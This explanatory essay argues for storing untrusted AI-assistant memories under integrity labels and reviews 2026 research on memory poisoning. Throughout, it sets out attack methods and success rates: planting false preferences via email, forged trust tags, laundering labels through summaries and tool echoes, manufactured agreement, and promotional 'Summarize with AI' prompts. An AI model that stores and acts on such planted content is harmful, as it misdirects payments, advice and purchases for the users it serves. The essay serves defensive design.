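# Storing untrusted memories under a low-integrity label instead of refusing to store them

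## Why an assistant might keep a memory it does not trust

Many AI assistants now have persistent memory, so they can store information in one session and use it in later ones. They also read email, web pages and documents for their users, and strangers write much of that text. An attacker can word an email so that the assistant stores a false claim or a harmful instruction, which may change what the assistant does weeks later. The simplest protection is to stop the assistant from storing anything once it has read outside text, but this also loses information the user would have wanted it to remember. The alternative is to store that information under a lasting label that marks its origin as untrusted, and to restrict what the assistant may do with anything that carries the label.

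### Memory that outlasts a session

An assistant of this kind combines a large language model with tools, which are software functions the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or send a message. An ordinary program passes text to and from the model and carries out the tool calls. The model works on the text in its context window, which is the limited amount it can process at one time. Each session starts with a new context window, and the model retains nothing from earlier sessions.

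Memory fills that gap. According to Microsoft (2026), current assistants keep preferences such as a user's writing style, context such as key contacts and recurring tasks, and standing instructions such as "always respond formally". *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that lie dormant in memory, tested four memory designs on one email assistant. In the simplest, the assistant keeps a list of short notes, and the program copies the whole list into the context window at every turn. In another, the program splits past conversations into 512-character chunks and, for each new message from the user, fetches the eight chunks closest to it in meaning. In both designs, the assistant repeatedly retrieves old entries, does the task and writes new entries.

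### From prompt injection to memory poisoning

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the system's operator may have written. It is dangerous because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email it has just opened as one run of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from content, and the model cannot reliably tell which source a given sentence came from. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) count both weaknesses among the causes of the problem in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study of attacks on assistant memory. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits these weaknesses by placing instructions in something the assistant will read, and the model follows them as though the user had typed them.

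Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into an assistant's persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. Without memory, the direct influence of injected text ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An assistant without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every invoice from then on, long after the email has left the context window.

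The delay makes the attack hard to notice. Entries that Piet and colleagues planted still worked after 100 harmless sessions. A researcher who examined 2,614 simulated attack runs reports that some attacks escaped any check that looked at one step at a time, and showed up only in later interactions (*AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, Homeland Security News Wire).

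Storing text also moves it to a more trusted position. An email enters the context window as tool output, which many defences check for attacks. A stored memory typically returns inside the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions at the head of the context window and which developers train models to trust highly. Piet and colleagues point out that defences built for tool outputs therefore miss stored memories.

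### Four ways in

Dash and colleagues sorted memory writes into four channels, according to what starts the write and what decides the content. They tested attacks through each channel on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, using MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 cases. The last two columns of the table show the share of attacks that got the attacker's content into memory. Where two kinds of attack used the same channel, the table gives both figures.

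| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Stored on OpenClaw | Stored on HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself | 18% and 68% | 43% and 76% |
| Standing policy | Incoming text that seems worth saving | The model's judgement, under a general instruction to save what is relevant | 8% and 32% | 65% and 73% |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of what happened | 45% | 85% |
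| Experience to procedure | A completed task | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | No such channel | 58% |

HERMES saves more readily and summarises sooner, which is the explanation Dash and colleagues offer for its higher figures. The rates themselves may not carry over to other assistants. Both systems ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and for email, Slack and web browsing the testers handed over the hostile text in a marked block instead of letting the assistant fetch it with a tool. (Dash and colleagues call these shares "attack success rates", although they count only storage. The term usually means the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and it has that meaning from here on.)

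The standing-policy channel matters most for the choice of defence, because an attack through it needs no command. A false statement worded like an ordinary office procedure is enough, since the assistant has orders to save useful procedures. Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt-injection detectors over their attacks. Without retraining, the best detector caught 84% of the attacks with a visible pattern and 42.5% of those that read like legitimate content. Retraining or adapting the detectors did not solve the problem. A filter that judges wording can do little when true and false sentences are worded the same way, and this is the main reason to judge by origin instead. Origin does seem to matter in practice. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents and found that memory writes from tool results and from other agents corrupted later answers more often than writes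 from user input did.

### Three steps, each of which has to succeed

Whatever the channel, an attack through memory has to get through three steps, which Piet and colleagues treat as three places to intercept it:

1. The assistant stores the attacker's content.
2. The memory system retrieves that content in a later session.
3. The retrieved content changes an answer or an action.

An attack through memory succeeds only if the assistant stores the hostile text, retrieves it later and acts on it. Yang and colleagues measured these steps separately in 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with one poisoned tool result in the first session. Four of the five memory systems they tested stored some version of the hostile text in about 98% or more of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which has a model extract facts from each session, stored it in 61%. Retrieval ranged from 33% to 90%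 of later sessions, but the attacker's aim was achieved in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. Even with the poisoned entry in the context window, the assistant did what the attacker wanted about a quarter of the time in four systems and 14% of the time in Mem0.

These losses are not a defence in themselves. When Yang and colleagues had a second model rewrite the hostile text to target each memory system, the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action rose from 24% to 64% in the system called Letta. An attacker may also need only one success, and even before any rewriting, the attack succeeded at least once in 46% of the worst-hit system's task sequences. Still, the figures suggest that storing a poisoned entry does not necessarily cause harm, and that the system's design affects how likely harm is.

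MPBench's results also suggest that an attack's success depends on more than whether it gets into memory. One kind of attack waits for the user to give an ordinary "yes" before it takes effect. It got into memory at similar rates on the two systems tested, 68% on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES. Of the entries that got in, 14% influenced a later session on OpenClaw and 93% on HERMES. Multiplying these rates gives about 9 in 100 attacks that completed both steps on OpenClaw and about 70 in 100 on HERMES. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks things up only when the model calls a search tool. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

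### Who does this in practice

As of late 2026, most known attacks on assistant memory come from researchers. Piet and colleagues cite demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini, and describe the earlier ones as mostly proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before the vendors patched them. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says attackers do not yet use the technique broadly. He adds that a poisoned assistant may show no malware or stolen password for ordinary security controls to find, so the lack of reported cases is less reassuring than it would be for other attacks.

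Some real-world cases come close to criminal attacks on assistants' memories. Microsoft found companies planting praise of themselves in them, but all of these companies were legitimate businesses. In a criminal campaign in May 2026, attackers published more than 34 malicious software packages that planted altered instruction files for coding assistants, according to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026). OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026) classes the campaign as an incident with direct harm. Such files last from session to session much as a memory does, but they arrived with installed software, not through anything the assistant read and chose to store, so a rule about memory writes would not have applied to them.

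### The refusal rule

The refusal rule breaks the first step. It is the policy of storing no new memory once a session has read untrusted content. Piet and colleagues implemented it, under the name "No-untrusted-write", in the program around the model, so that the model has no say in it:

1. When a session opens, set a flag to "trusted".
2. When the model calls a tool that can return untrusted content, such as a mailbox search, set the flag to "untrusted".
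3. Leave the flag there until the session ends, whatever happens next.
4. Before every memory write, check the flag. If it stands at "untrusted", skip the write.

The third line treats everything the model produces once the email is in the context window as tainted, meaning influenced, or possibly influenced, by untrusted content. The rule looks heavy-handed, but it follows from the weakness described above, since nobody can say with confidence which later sentences the email influenced.

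In return, the rule guarantees that text from a listed tool never reaches memory, however cleverly the attacker words it. No detector can guarantee that. But the developer has to list every tool that can return outside text, and text from a forgotten tool can still reach memory. The rule also doesn't remove entries stored before it took effect, and an injected instruction can still do damage in the session in which the assistant reads it. Text can also arrive without a tool. The companies in Microsoft's investigation used links that fill in the user's message box, which would leave the flag at "trusted".

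An invented example shows what an assistant loses by refusing to store untrusted memories. A user asks her assistant to go through the morning's email. In one message, her plumber writes that he will come on Thursday at nine, that he has a new phone number, and that she should pay his bill to his new bank account. She had given the assistant his old number and account details herself in a session some months earlier.

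Under the refusal rule, the mailbox search flips the flag, so the assistant stores none of the three facts. Its memory is then out of date as well as incomplete, because it still holds the old number and the old account as trusted. If the user says later in the same session that she would like the same plumber for the boiler in spring, the assistant does not store that either, even though she said it herself. An assistant that writes to memory only when a session ends, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, would lose even what she said before it opened the mailbox.

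Even under the refusal rule, the assistant can search the mailbox again on Wednesday evening and find the appointment, because the email is still there. Searching again may not help if the fact came from a web page that has since changed, or if nobody thinks to look for it. For example, an assistant asked in March to ring the plumber has no particular reason to search old mail for a newer number if it already has one in memory. How much the rule hinders the assistant in practice depends on how often people need facts that came from outside, and experiments have measured this effect for a few typical ways of using an email assistant.

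### Keeping the facts under a label

The alternative is to store the memory with an integrity label, a mark that records how far the data's origin can be trusted. Two values are enough to begin with. Text the user typed when no untrusted content was present gets the high value. A stored memory that derives from untrusted content gets the low value and is called a low-integrity entry. These entries and the rules that restrict their use make up the low-integrity tier. Because the attacker's content may pass the first step, the protection moves to the second and third steps, with limits on when the memory system may retrieve a low-integrity entry and what the assistant may do after that. Dash and colleagues similarly propose that each entry carry a record of its source, so that retrieval can demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources.

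The label records where a memory came from, not whether it is true. The plumber's message may be genuine, or a fraudster may have sent it under the plumber's name, but it gets the same label either way because it came from an outside email. A memory with a high label can also be false, since users misremember and mistype. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what an AI agent did and why, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports a claim. A false memory can cause an action while supporting no claim. The label tracks only possible influence, so someone has to check by other means whether the bank account really belongs to the plumber, for instance by calling him on the old number.

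Refusal keeps text from the listed tools out of the store without relying on any later safeguard. A low-integrity tier gives up that property and has more parts that can fail. The store may contain an attacker's sentences, so safety depends on the label surviving every summary and rewrite, and on checks working each time an entry is retrieved. In return, the assistant can treat a fact according to what someone wants to do with it, which is impossible if the fact was never stored. The plumber's three facts carry the same label but very different risks. If the appointment is false, the user wastes a morning. A false phone number could connect her to a fraudster, and a false bank account could cost her the price of the job. With the tier, the assistant can tell her on Wednesday that, according to an email, the plumber comes tomorrow at nine, and still send no money to the new account on the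 strength of that email alone.

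## How an entry gets its label and keeps it

When the assistant is about to store the plumber's appointment, the program around the model has a record of where each piece of text in the context window came from. The user typed one piece, the mailbox tool returned another, and a memory lookup supplied a third. The developer has already decided which of these channels to trust. As *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) states, this assumes that the program sets an item's origin from the channel it arrived through, never from its wording, and that the channel is authentic.

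Once the sources are sorted, the program still has to work out which of them a new memory came from. The label then has to stay with the information through every later summary and rewrite.

### How much text one label covers

The crudest method gives the whole session one label. It uses the same flag as the refusal rule, but once the flag is "untrusted", the program stores new entries with the low label instead of skipping them. After the mailbox search, the plumber's three facts and the user's own remark about the boiler all get the low label.

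Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, a proposed security layer that controls what an agent reads, remembers and does, give an example with two-part labels, one part for integrity and one for confidentiality. A session contains a user preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted and public). A single label for all three has to be as strict as the strictest source on each scale, so the session becomes untrusted and secret, although no source in it was both. The harmless preference now counts as a secret that a stranger may have written. (Zou and colleagues treat the email as trusted here, unlike the incoming mail in the plumber example.)

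Security researchers call this spread label creep. Restrictive labels pass from one piece of data to the next until they cover nearly everything and no longer distinguish one piece from another. An analyst can trace a value through an ordinary program's source code, but not through a language model. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, a defence that tracks labels within a single session, point out that every piece of text in a model's history could in theory influence its next tool call. A cautious tracker therefore marks everything after the first untrusted text, as the refusal rule does. The system then stops harmless actions to ask for approval, and a user who is asked constantly may start approving requests without reading them.

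Persistent memory makes label creep worse because it carries labels from one session to the next. Suppose a low-integrity entry from Monday's email is loaded on Tuesday into a session where the user opens no outside text. If that entry taints the session, everything the assistant stores on Tuesday also gets the low label, and each new entry can taint another session. If the program copies every note into the context window, a single low-integrity entry would taint every later session from its first message.

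A finer method gives each entry its own label, based on the texts in the model's context when it wrote that entry. This is the simplest setting in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a memory defence that records which earlier items each new entry came from. An entry keeps its high label if the assistant wrote it before opening the mailbox, or in a session where the memory system fetched only trusted notes. But the advantage over a session label shrinks as the context window fills. If the assistant opens an email at the start of a long session, that email is in context for nearly everything it writes afterwards, so the two methods give much the same result.

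The finest method looks for the particular passages behind each entry. Zou and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Split the conversation into passages, each from one known source.
2. Extract the facts that might be worth storing.
3. For each fact, find the passages that support it.
4. Search for the least restrictive label under which the fact still holds up, within a set tolerance λ for lost usefulness.
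5. If several labels qualify and none of them is stricter than another, keep them all instead of merging them into the worst case.

For the morning's email, this means the boiler remark gets a high label, because the user's own sentence supports it, and the plumber's three facts get a low one. Step 4 also covers facts with more than one source. If the user mentions the Thursday appointment herself, her sentence is enough to support it, and the email's label no longer matters. Step 5 matters only when labels have two parts, because with integrity alone, one of the two values is always stricter. "Trusted and secret" is stricter than "untrusted and public" on secrecy but looser on integrity, so neither is the minimum.

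A session label never marks a tainted entry as clean, but Zou and colleagues consider it unusable in practice. The passage method is usable, but they acknowledge that it depends on splitting the text correctly. An attacker can blur where one source ends and the next begins, and an entry may then get a label that is too high. They accept this risk because other layers of their design still limit what a tool can do.

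Step 3 has a second weakness because it looks for text that supports the note, while taint depends on what influenced the note. Suppose the user says, "Use his new account once I've rung him to check", and hostile wording in the email leads the model to store only "Use his new account". The user's sentence appears to support the note, so the note could get a high label even though the email caused the dangerous omission.

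### What MemLineage stores with each entry

A label is easier to check later if the program also keeps the facts behind it. MemLineage stores each memory as a record with these fields:

| Field | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ID | A unique identifier | Later entries can name this one as a parent |
| Content | The text of the memory | The assistant reads it |
| Writer | The user, a particular agent, a tool or an outside party | Identifies whose key signed the record |
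| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data behind the entry | Confirms whether a given document is that original |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the model's context at the time of writing | Ties the entry to what the model had in view |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 | Serves as the integrity label |
| Parents | The IDs of entries that may have influenced this one | Lets a program trace the entry back |
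| Weights | A number from 0 to 1 for each parent | Estimates how strong each influence was |
| Time and nonce | The time of writing and 16 bytes used only once | Distinguishes records that otherwise look the same |
| Signature | The writer's digital signature over all the other fields | Exposes any later change |

The fingerprints are hashes, short values computed from the data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash completely. A hash can confirm that a saved email is the one behind an entry, but nobody can reconstruct the email from the hash, so an investigator still needs a copy of the email.

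Trust level 0 means trusted, 1 means derived from trusted entries, 2 means derived from untrusted ones, and 3 means external. In the two-value scheme used so far, levels 0 and 1 correspond to a high label and 2 and 3 to a low one. Ouyang and Hou also describe semi-trusted sources, such as audited tools, whose results an attacker may still influence. The scale has no level for these results, so a developer has to decide whether to store them as trusted or as external.

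The signature protects the label in storage. Someone who changes a label from 3 to 0 in the database cannot produce a matching signature without the writer's private key, and the program drops any record that fails the check. But a signature proves only who wrote the record, so the assistant's summary of a hostile email also carries a valid signature. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the assistant summarised an external document and stored the summary under the user's own key. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted, while MemLineage followed the parent field back to the document and marked the summary as external.

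### Keeping the label out of the model's reach

If a developer writes the label into the note itself, for instance "From an unverified email: the plumber has a new account," the model might drop the first four words the next time it rewrites its notes. An attacker can also add false reassurances to the text. Louck tested attacks that contained forged remarks such as "[Bank-confirmed]", and a detector that used a language model to judge the content let 12.9% of them through. The forgeries had no effect on Louck's own system, TMA-NM, because its program takes the origin from the channel and ignores any claims in the text.

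Zou and colleagues argue that a security check placed inside the model's context can fail along with whatever it protects, since one successful injection may subvert both. The label therefore belongs in a field that only the surrounding program can write, though the model may still propose text for storage.

When MemLineage returns an entry to the context window, it wraps the entry in markers that show its trust level. The model can consider that level, but the check before a tool call reads the markers directly and ignores what the model reports about which memories it used. Ouyang and Hou design the markers so that the model cannot reproduce them as ordinary text. Otherwise an attacker could write an email that appears to close the untrusted block and open a trusted one.

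Many memory products, including Mem0, complicate this by rewriting what they store. Louck tested TMA-NM on top of Mem0, keeping the labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not alter. Across six models, the attack succeeded in half of 96 runs without the protection and in none with it, and the assistant completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without it. The test used only two attack scenarios, but it shows that labels can survive in a store that rewrites its text. For this to work in general, the program needs a record of which old entries the store merged into each new one, because the new entry inherits its origin from them.

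The arrangement also fails if the agent can reach its memory by another route, and Zou and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on there being none. For example, an assistant that keeps its notes in ordinary files and has a general file-editing tool could rewrite a note without the labelling program detecting the change.

### Summaries and merged notes

Assistants regularly turn old notes into new ones, and the program has to decide what label the result inherits. In MemLineage, the parents of a new entry are the items in the context window when the model wrote it. Each parent gets a weight between 0 and 1 as an estimate of its influence. The developer picks a threshold, written τ (tau), and a parent counts only if its weight is greater than τ. The new entry takes the worst trust level among the parents that count:

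trust(new entry) = the maximum, over all parents, of [weight > τ] × trust(parent)

The square bracket equals 1 if the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant merges four entries into one note about tradespeople. The user typed three of them, which have trust level 0, and the fourth came from the plumber's email and has level 3. If the email's weight is 0.5 and τ is 0.30, the merged note gets level 3. The electrician's number in that note then also counts as external, even though the user supplied it herself.

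A developer can avoid that loss by summarising high-integrity and low-integrity entries separately. If the model sees only trusted entries while writing the first note, the program can label that note correctly without estimating what influenced it. The user ends up with two notes about tradespeople, which is a little untidy, but the electrician's number stays usable.

The formula copies the parent's number, so a summary of a level 3 document gets level 3 rather than level 2, the level meant for derived entries. If all sources are at level 0 or 3, the formula never produces a 1 or a 2. Ouyang and Hou accordingly list the summary of an external document as external in their results. This does no harm as long as later checks treat levels 2 and 3 alike, but a designer who wanted different rules for original text and summaries would need an extra step.

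Ouyang and Hou prove that, under this rule, an untrusted label passes along a chain of summaries of any length if every weight exceeds τ. If an entry has level 2 or 3 and its weight in the next entry is above τ, the next entry gets at least the same level, and the same argument applies to each later link. The result gives no protection once a single weight drops to τ or below.

It also depends on a complete list of parents. MemLineage's program helps by recording the items from the latest retrieval and attaching them to the next memory write, so that a parent isn't left out just because the calling code failed to declare it. Taken literally, though, this description means that each retrieval replaces the previous one in the program's list. If the assistant fetches an email and then looks something up in the address book, the email would no longer count as a parent, even though it is still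 in the context window. Keeping every item since the start of the session would fix this but would cause more label creep.

### Estimating influence

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The first, which they call Coarse, gives a weight of 1 to everything the program fetched, whether or not the model used it. The second uses another language model as a judge to score each parent's influence. The third reads the influence from attention values, the numbers inside a model that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text. This method works only if the developer can inspect the model's internals. Ouyang and Hou run their threshold experiments with Coarse and the judge, and leave attention for later work.

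Coarse keeps every untrusted label as long as τ is below 1. At τ = 1, no parent counts, because no weight can exceed 1. Keeping every label brings label creep back in full. In a scripted test of 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together, a check that treated the whole context as untrusted allowed none, while one that traced each sensitive value separately allowed nine.

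The judge is meant to reduce this over-labelling, but it has to read the attacker's text to score it, and a hostile email might contain instructions to report a low influence. Ouyang and Hou therefore pass the text to the judge as quoted data and tell the judge to treat it as data. They also allow at most 20 items and cut each one off at a limit of 2,000, which they give as characters in one place and bytes in another. An attacker could put the important sentence past the cut-off in a long email, where the judge would not see it and so could not recognise its influence.

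Errors can also make the weight too low. If the judge times out, MemLineage assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as triggering safety. But under their rule, a low weight removes the parent from consideration, so a network failure could turn a summary of an untrusted email into a trusted memory. A weight of 1 would be the safe response to a timeout.

### How a label gets lost

To see how the threshold behaves over several summaries, Ouyang and Hou assume that the judge starts out confident and becomes less so at each step. The k-th summary in a chain gives its parent a weight of 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1). With τ at 0.30, this produces the following result:

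| Summary | Weight of the previous entry | Above 0.30? | Label of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.900 | Yes | External |
| 2nd | 0.630 | Yes | External |
| 3rd | 0.441 | Yes | External |
| 4th | 0.309 | Yes | External |
| 5th | 0.216 | No | Trusted |

The fourth summary is as untrusted as the original email, but the fifth is fully trusted, and so is anything the assistant later derives from the fifth alone. If the assistant rewrote its household notes once a week, the plumber's new account number would become trusted in the fifth week, even if every version had contained the same digits.

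A higher threshold therefore gives less protection, because it removes more parents. By the arithmetic above, the label survives three summaries if τ is below 0.441 and five if τ is below about 0.216. Ouyang and Hou recommend at most 0.30 for three summaries. For five, they give "at most 0.10" in one place and "below 0.10" in another. Their results agree with the formula, but they tested only seven values of τ, with none between 0.10 and 0.30 or between 0.30 and 0.50. The recommended values are the highest tested values below these limits. They are stricter than necessary, so following them does not weaken security.

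The assumed weights are a bigger limitation. A script supplied them instead of a real judge, so the experiment shows what happens if scores fall by 30% at each step, but not whether they do. A real judge might give a copied account number a score near 1 every time, or it might miss the connection at the first summary.

The fifth summary becomes trusted because the formula returns a maximum of 0, which means trusted, when no parent's influence exceeds the threshold. In security terms, this default is permissive because it fails open, meaning that it grants permission when information is missing. Ouyang and Hou call it "the conservative choice", arguing that the program should not invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they later acknowledge that it is the most permissive default for the check on tool calls and suggest that developers could make it untrusted instead.

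Ouyang and Hou tested three ways to exploit the default. In the first, an entry reaches memory with no recorded parent. In the second, an attacker surrounds the hostile text with trusted material that receives most of the credit. With τ at 0.30, an external parent with a weight of 0.20 lost its label, while one with a weight of 0.50 kept it. The third is the chain of summaries just described. Stricter settings stopped all three by refusing sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, counting every parent with a weight above zero, and lowering τ for repeated summaries.

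The first of these settings also blocks legitimate entries. An instruction that the user tells the assistant to remember has no parents either, because it is an original. A program could use the writer field to accept parentless entries from the user and distrust those from the assistant. But that works only if the program signs nothing with the user's key except what the user typed, and in the two-session test described above, it signed the assistant's summary with that key.

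### Hiding text before the model writes

Zhong and colleagues deal with uncertain influence in a different order. MemLineage lets the model read everything and afterwards estimates what mattered. RTBAS makes the estimate first:

1. Before the model produces its next output, a screener picks out the passages that seem relevant.
2. The program combines the labels of those passages into one label, as strict as the strictest of them on each scale.
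3. It hides every passage whose label does not fit within the combined one.
4. The model works from what is left, and its output gets the combined label.

If the screener wrongly ignores an untrusted email, the program hides the email from the model. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the output gets an unnecessarily low label. According to Zhong and colleagues, a mistake can therefore inconvenience the user or leave a task unfinished, but it cannot compromise security.

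This matters because the estimates are often wrong. Zhong and colleagues used 40 labelled test cases to train a small network to predict, from attention values, which passages an output depended on. It was right 81% of the time on data held back for testing. Under a rule like MemLineage's, some of the errors would remove the untrusted label from entries that should keep it.

RTBAS protects actions within one session, so applying it to memory is an extrapolation, but the adaptation seems straightforward. At the end of a session, the program could first hide all untrusted text, along with everything the model wrote after reading it, then have the model take notes on the rest and store them with a high label. It could then show the model the full session and store any further notes with a low label. The notes from the first pass would include the user's remark about the boiler, and those from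 the second would include the plumber's new number, with no weights involved. The second pass requires another model call and may repeat some facts from the first.

### Three ways to launder an origin

Louck uses "laundering" for any change that removes the sign of an item's untrusted origin but leaves its effect intact, and describes three ways it can happen. Any of them could make the plumber's new bank account look trustworthy.

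In self-summarisation, the assistant rewrites an untrusted email in its own words. The new note looks like the assistant's own observation and may lose its link to the email. TMA-NM addresses this by giving anything derived from untrusted content the lowest trust level among its sources, however harmless the new wording looks.

In the second route, the assistant passes the account number to a trusted tool, which checks its format and returns it. The number is now the output of a trusted tool, but it stays untrusted because TMA-NM gives the output the lowest trust level among everything that went into the call. TMA-NM does this without inspecting how the tool works.

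The third route is manufactured agreement. An attacker sends several emails and puts up a web page, all with the same account number, and a system that counts matching sources treats them as confirmation. TMA-NM ignores untrusted sources when it counts, and raises an item's standing only through independent trusted sources or the user's approval of a specific action. MemLineage's rule also resists this route because an entry takes the label of its least trusted parent, so an entry with external parents stays external no matter how many of them agree.

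The rule for tool calls has a gap when the untrusted text is already stored in the tool. Zhong and colleagues describe a payment app in which an attacker sends the user a small amount and writes instructions in the transaction description. When the assistant later requests the list of transactions, the call contains nothing untrusted, but the result includes the attacker's text. Similarly, the assistant might copy a date from an untrusted email into the user's calendar and read it back a week later as the user's own appointment. TMA-NM handles these cases only if the developer keeps such tools off the list of trusted ones, so it still depends on the assumption that every origin label is correct from the start. RTBAS allows different labels for different parts of one tool result, so a developer could trust the amount and date of a payment but not its description.

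### What the three theorems prove

Louck calls a defence malleable if some combination of the three routes can raise an item's standing without real consent from the user or a trusted source. To study this, Louck built a formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent confirmations, and had a program check every state the model can reach. The security condition is that no item of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action, such as a payment, unless it has those confirmations or the user has just approved that very action. There are three results:

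1. A check that relies on an item's content, or on a derivation link that depends on the content, is not enough. The program found a sequence that defeats it: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. Recording the origin at the time of writing is necessary. With that step switched off, the program found a violation.
3. Recording the origin permanently, and raising an item's standing only by the approved routes, is sufficient. The condition held in all 3,270 reachable states.

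All three concern this small model. For the third, the program confirmed that no single step can break the condition, even from states the system would never reach, and Louck argues by hand that the same holds for any number of slots and sessions. The general case does not yet have a complete machine-checked proof.

The third result is also less surprising than it sounds, because in the model an item can trigger an action only if it meets the security condition, and paraphrasing cannot change the field that records its origin. The proof confirms that the design is consistent, but it doesn't show that a real assistant can work out which notes derive from which emails, because that knowledge is an assumption of the model.

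The first result makes the opposite assumption about lineage, that paraphrasing an item can change its derivation link. Whether the theorem applies to MemLineage therefore depends on how MemLineage sets its weights. The assumption is reasonable when a judge sets them, because the weight depends on the wording, an attacker controls some of the wording, and a low enough weight makes the entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk. With Coarse, the program records every fetched item as a parent with a weight of 1, which paraphrasing cannot change, so the theorem does not apply. Coarse would still fail if a parent were missing.

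Louck's experiments have the same limit. They test a lineage defence in the style of MemLineage, but it uses a rule that Louck wrote, not Ouyang and Hou's code. The rule traces links perfectly while they exist and trusts any item without a conclusive link. Across three models, self-summarisation attacks succeeded against it 78% of the time and tool-echo attacks 74%. When Louck changed the rule to refuse unclear cases, self-summarisation fell to 0% and tool echo stayed at 74%, but the rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. These figures measure what happens after a link has gone missing or points to the wrong source, not how often MemLineage would lose a link.

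TMA-NM needs much the same information as MemLineage, because a note can inherit the trust of its sources only if the program can identify them. Counting everything in the context window as a source causes label creep, while trying to identify the source of each value can lead to mistakes. Louck lists this among the limitations: one of the supporting studies identified sources by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value, and a dependable method would have to track each value through the whole system.

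MemLineage and TMA-NM differ mainly in whether an estimate may remove an entry's untrusted label. MemLineage allows this when it uses a judge, which is how an entry can lose its label. With Coarse weights, MemLineage does not allow it and passes on labels in nearly the same way as TMA-NM. For the plumber's account number, it is safer to use an estimate to decide what the model may see before it writes a note, as RTBAS does, and never to let a low score alone turn an untrusted note into a trusted one.

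## Limiting when low-integrity entries are retrieved

A stored entry has no effect until the program puts it into the model's context window. In many memory systems, the program chooses which entries to add with a similarity search. An embedding model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the user's question in the same way and gives the assistant the entries whose lists are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones.

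Retrieval ranking doesn't take trust into account. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of memory defences, points out that a convincing hostile entry can rank as highly as a legitimate one. It may well rank higher, because an attacker can copy the wording of the question they expect, while the user's own remarks weren't phrased with that question in mind. If a user asks for the plumber's phone number, an email containing "The plumber's phone number is" will probably match better than her old note about ringing Dave when the tap leaked.

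### When a false memory only changes an answer

A check on tool calls can't prevent harm from the answer itself. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to get AI assistants to favour their products. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links to assistants in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

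The typical prompt was attached to a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks for a comparison of cloud suppliers. Without needing to call a tool that could do damage, the assistant recommends the company from the planted memory, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract worth millions.

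Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its own Copilot no longer showed several of the behaviours reported earlier.

If a program trusted everything in the message box, it would give a high-integrity label to a memory that came from a link, and limits on low-integrity entries would not apply to it. The program therefore has to treat text from a link as untrusted, even if the user presses send.

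### What false entries did to one memory system

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the damage to answers in a test without tool calls, using LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Karunanidhi loaded the histories into Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, with one entry per exchange and a separate store of roughly 250 entries for each question. Aegis retrieved the 15 best matches, and a reader model had to answer from those alone or say that they didn't contain the answer.

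For each of 120 questions, another model then invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it using the question's wording. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false entries said 15. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. They contained no instructions, and Aegis's write filter refused none of them, though it had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

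False entries filled 20% of the retrieved places, or three out of 15, so the search evidently fetched all three for every question, and one of them always ranked first.

Karunanidhi treats the result as a lower bound on the damage, because the attacker wrote the entries in one attempt and didn't tune them to the search. But the model that wrote the false entries had both the question and the true answer, which is an unusual advantage, since a stranger would seldom know which personal question a user will ask. A request for a plumber's phone number is easier to predict, because most people who have a plumber will eventually want it.

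### Leaving entries out until the user asks

The strictest limit is to filter by label, so that the program searches only high-integrity entries by default. If the user asks for outside material, for instance with "What did the plumber's email say?", the program runs a second search over the low-integrity entries. An entry's wording can't get it past the filter if its label is correct.

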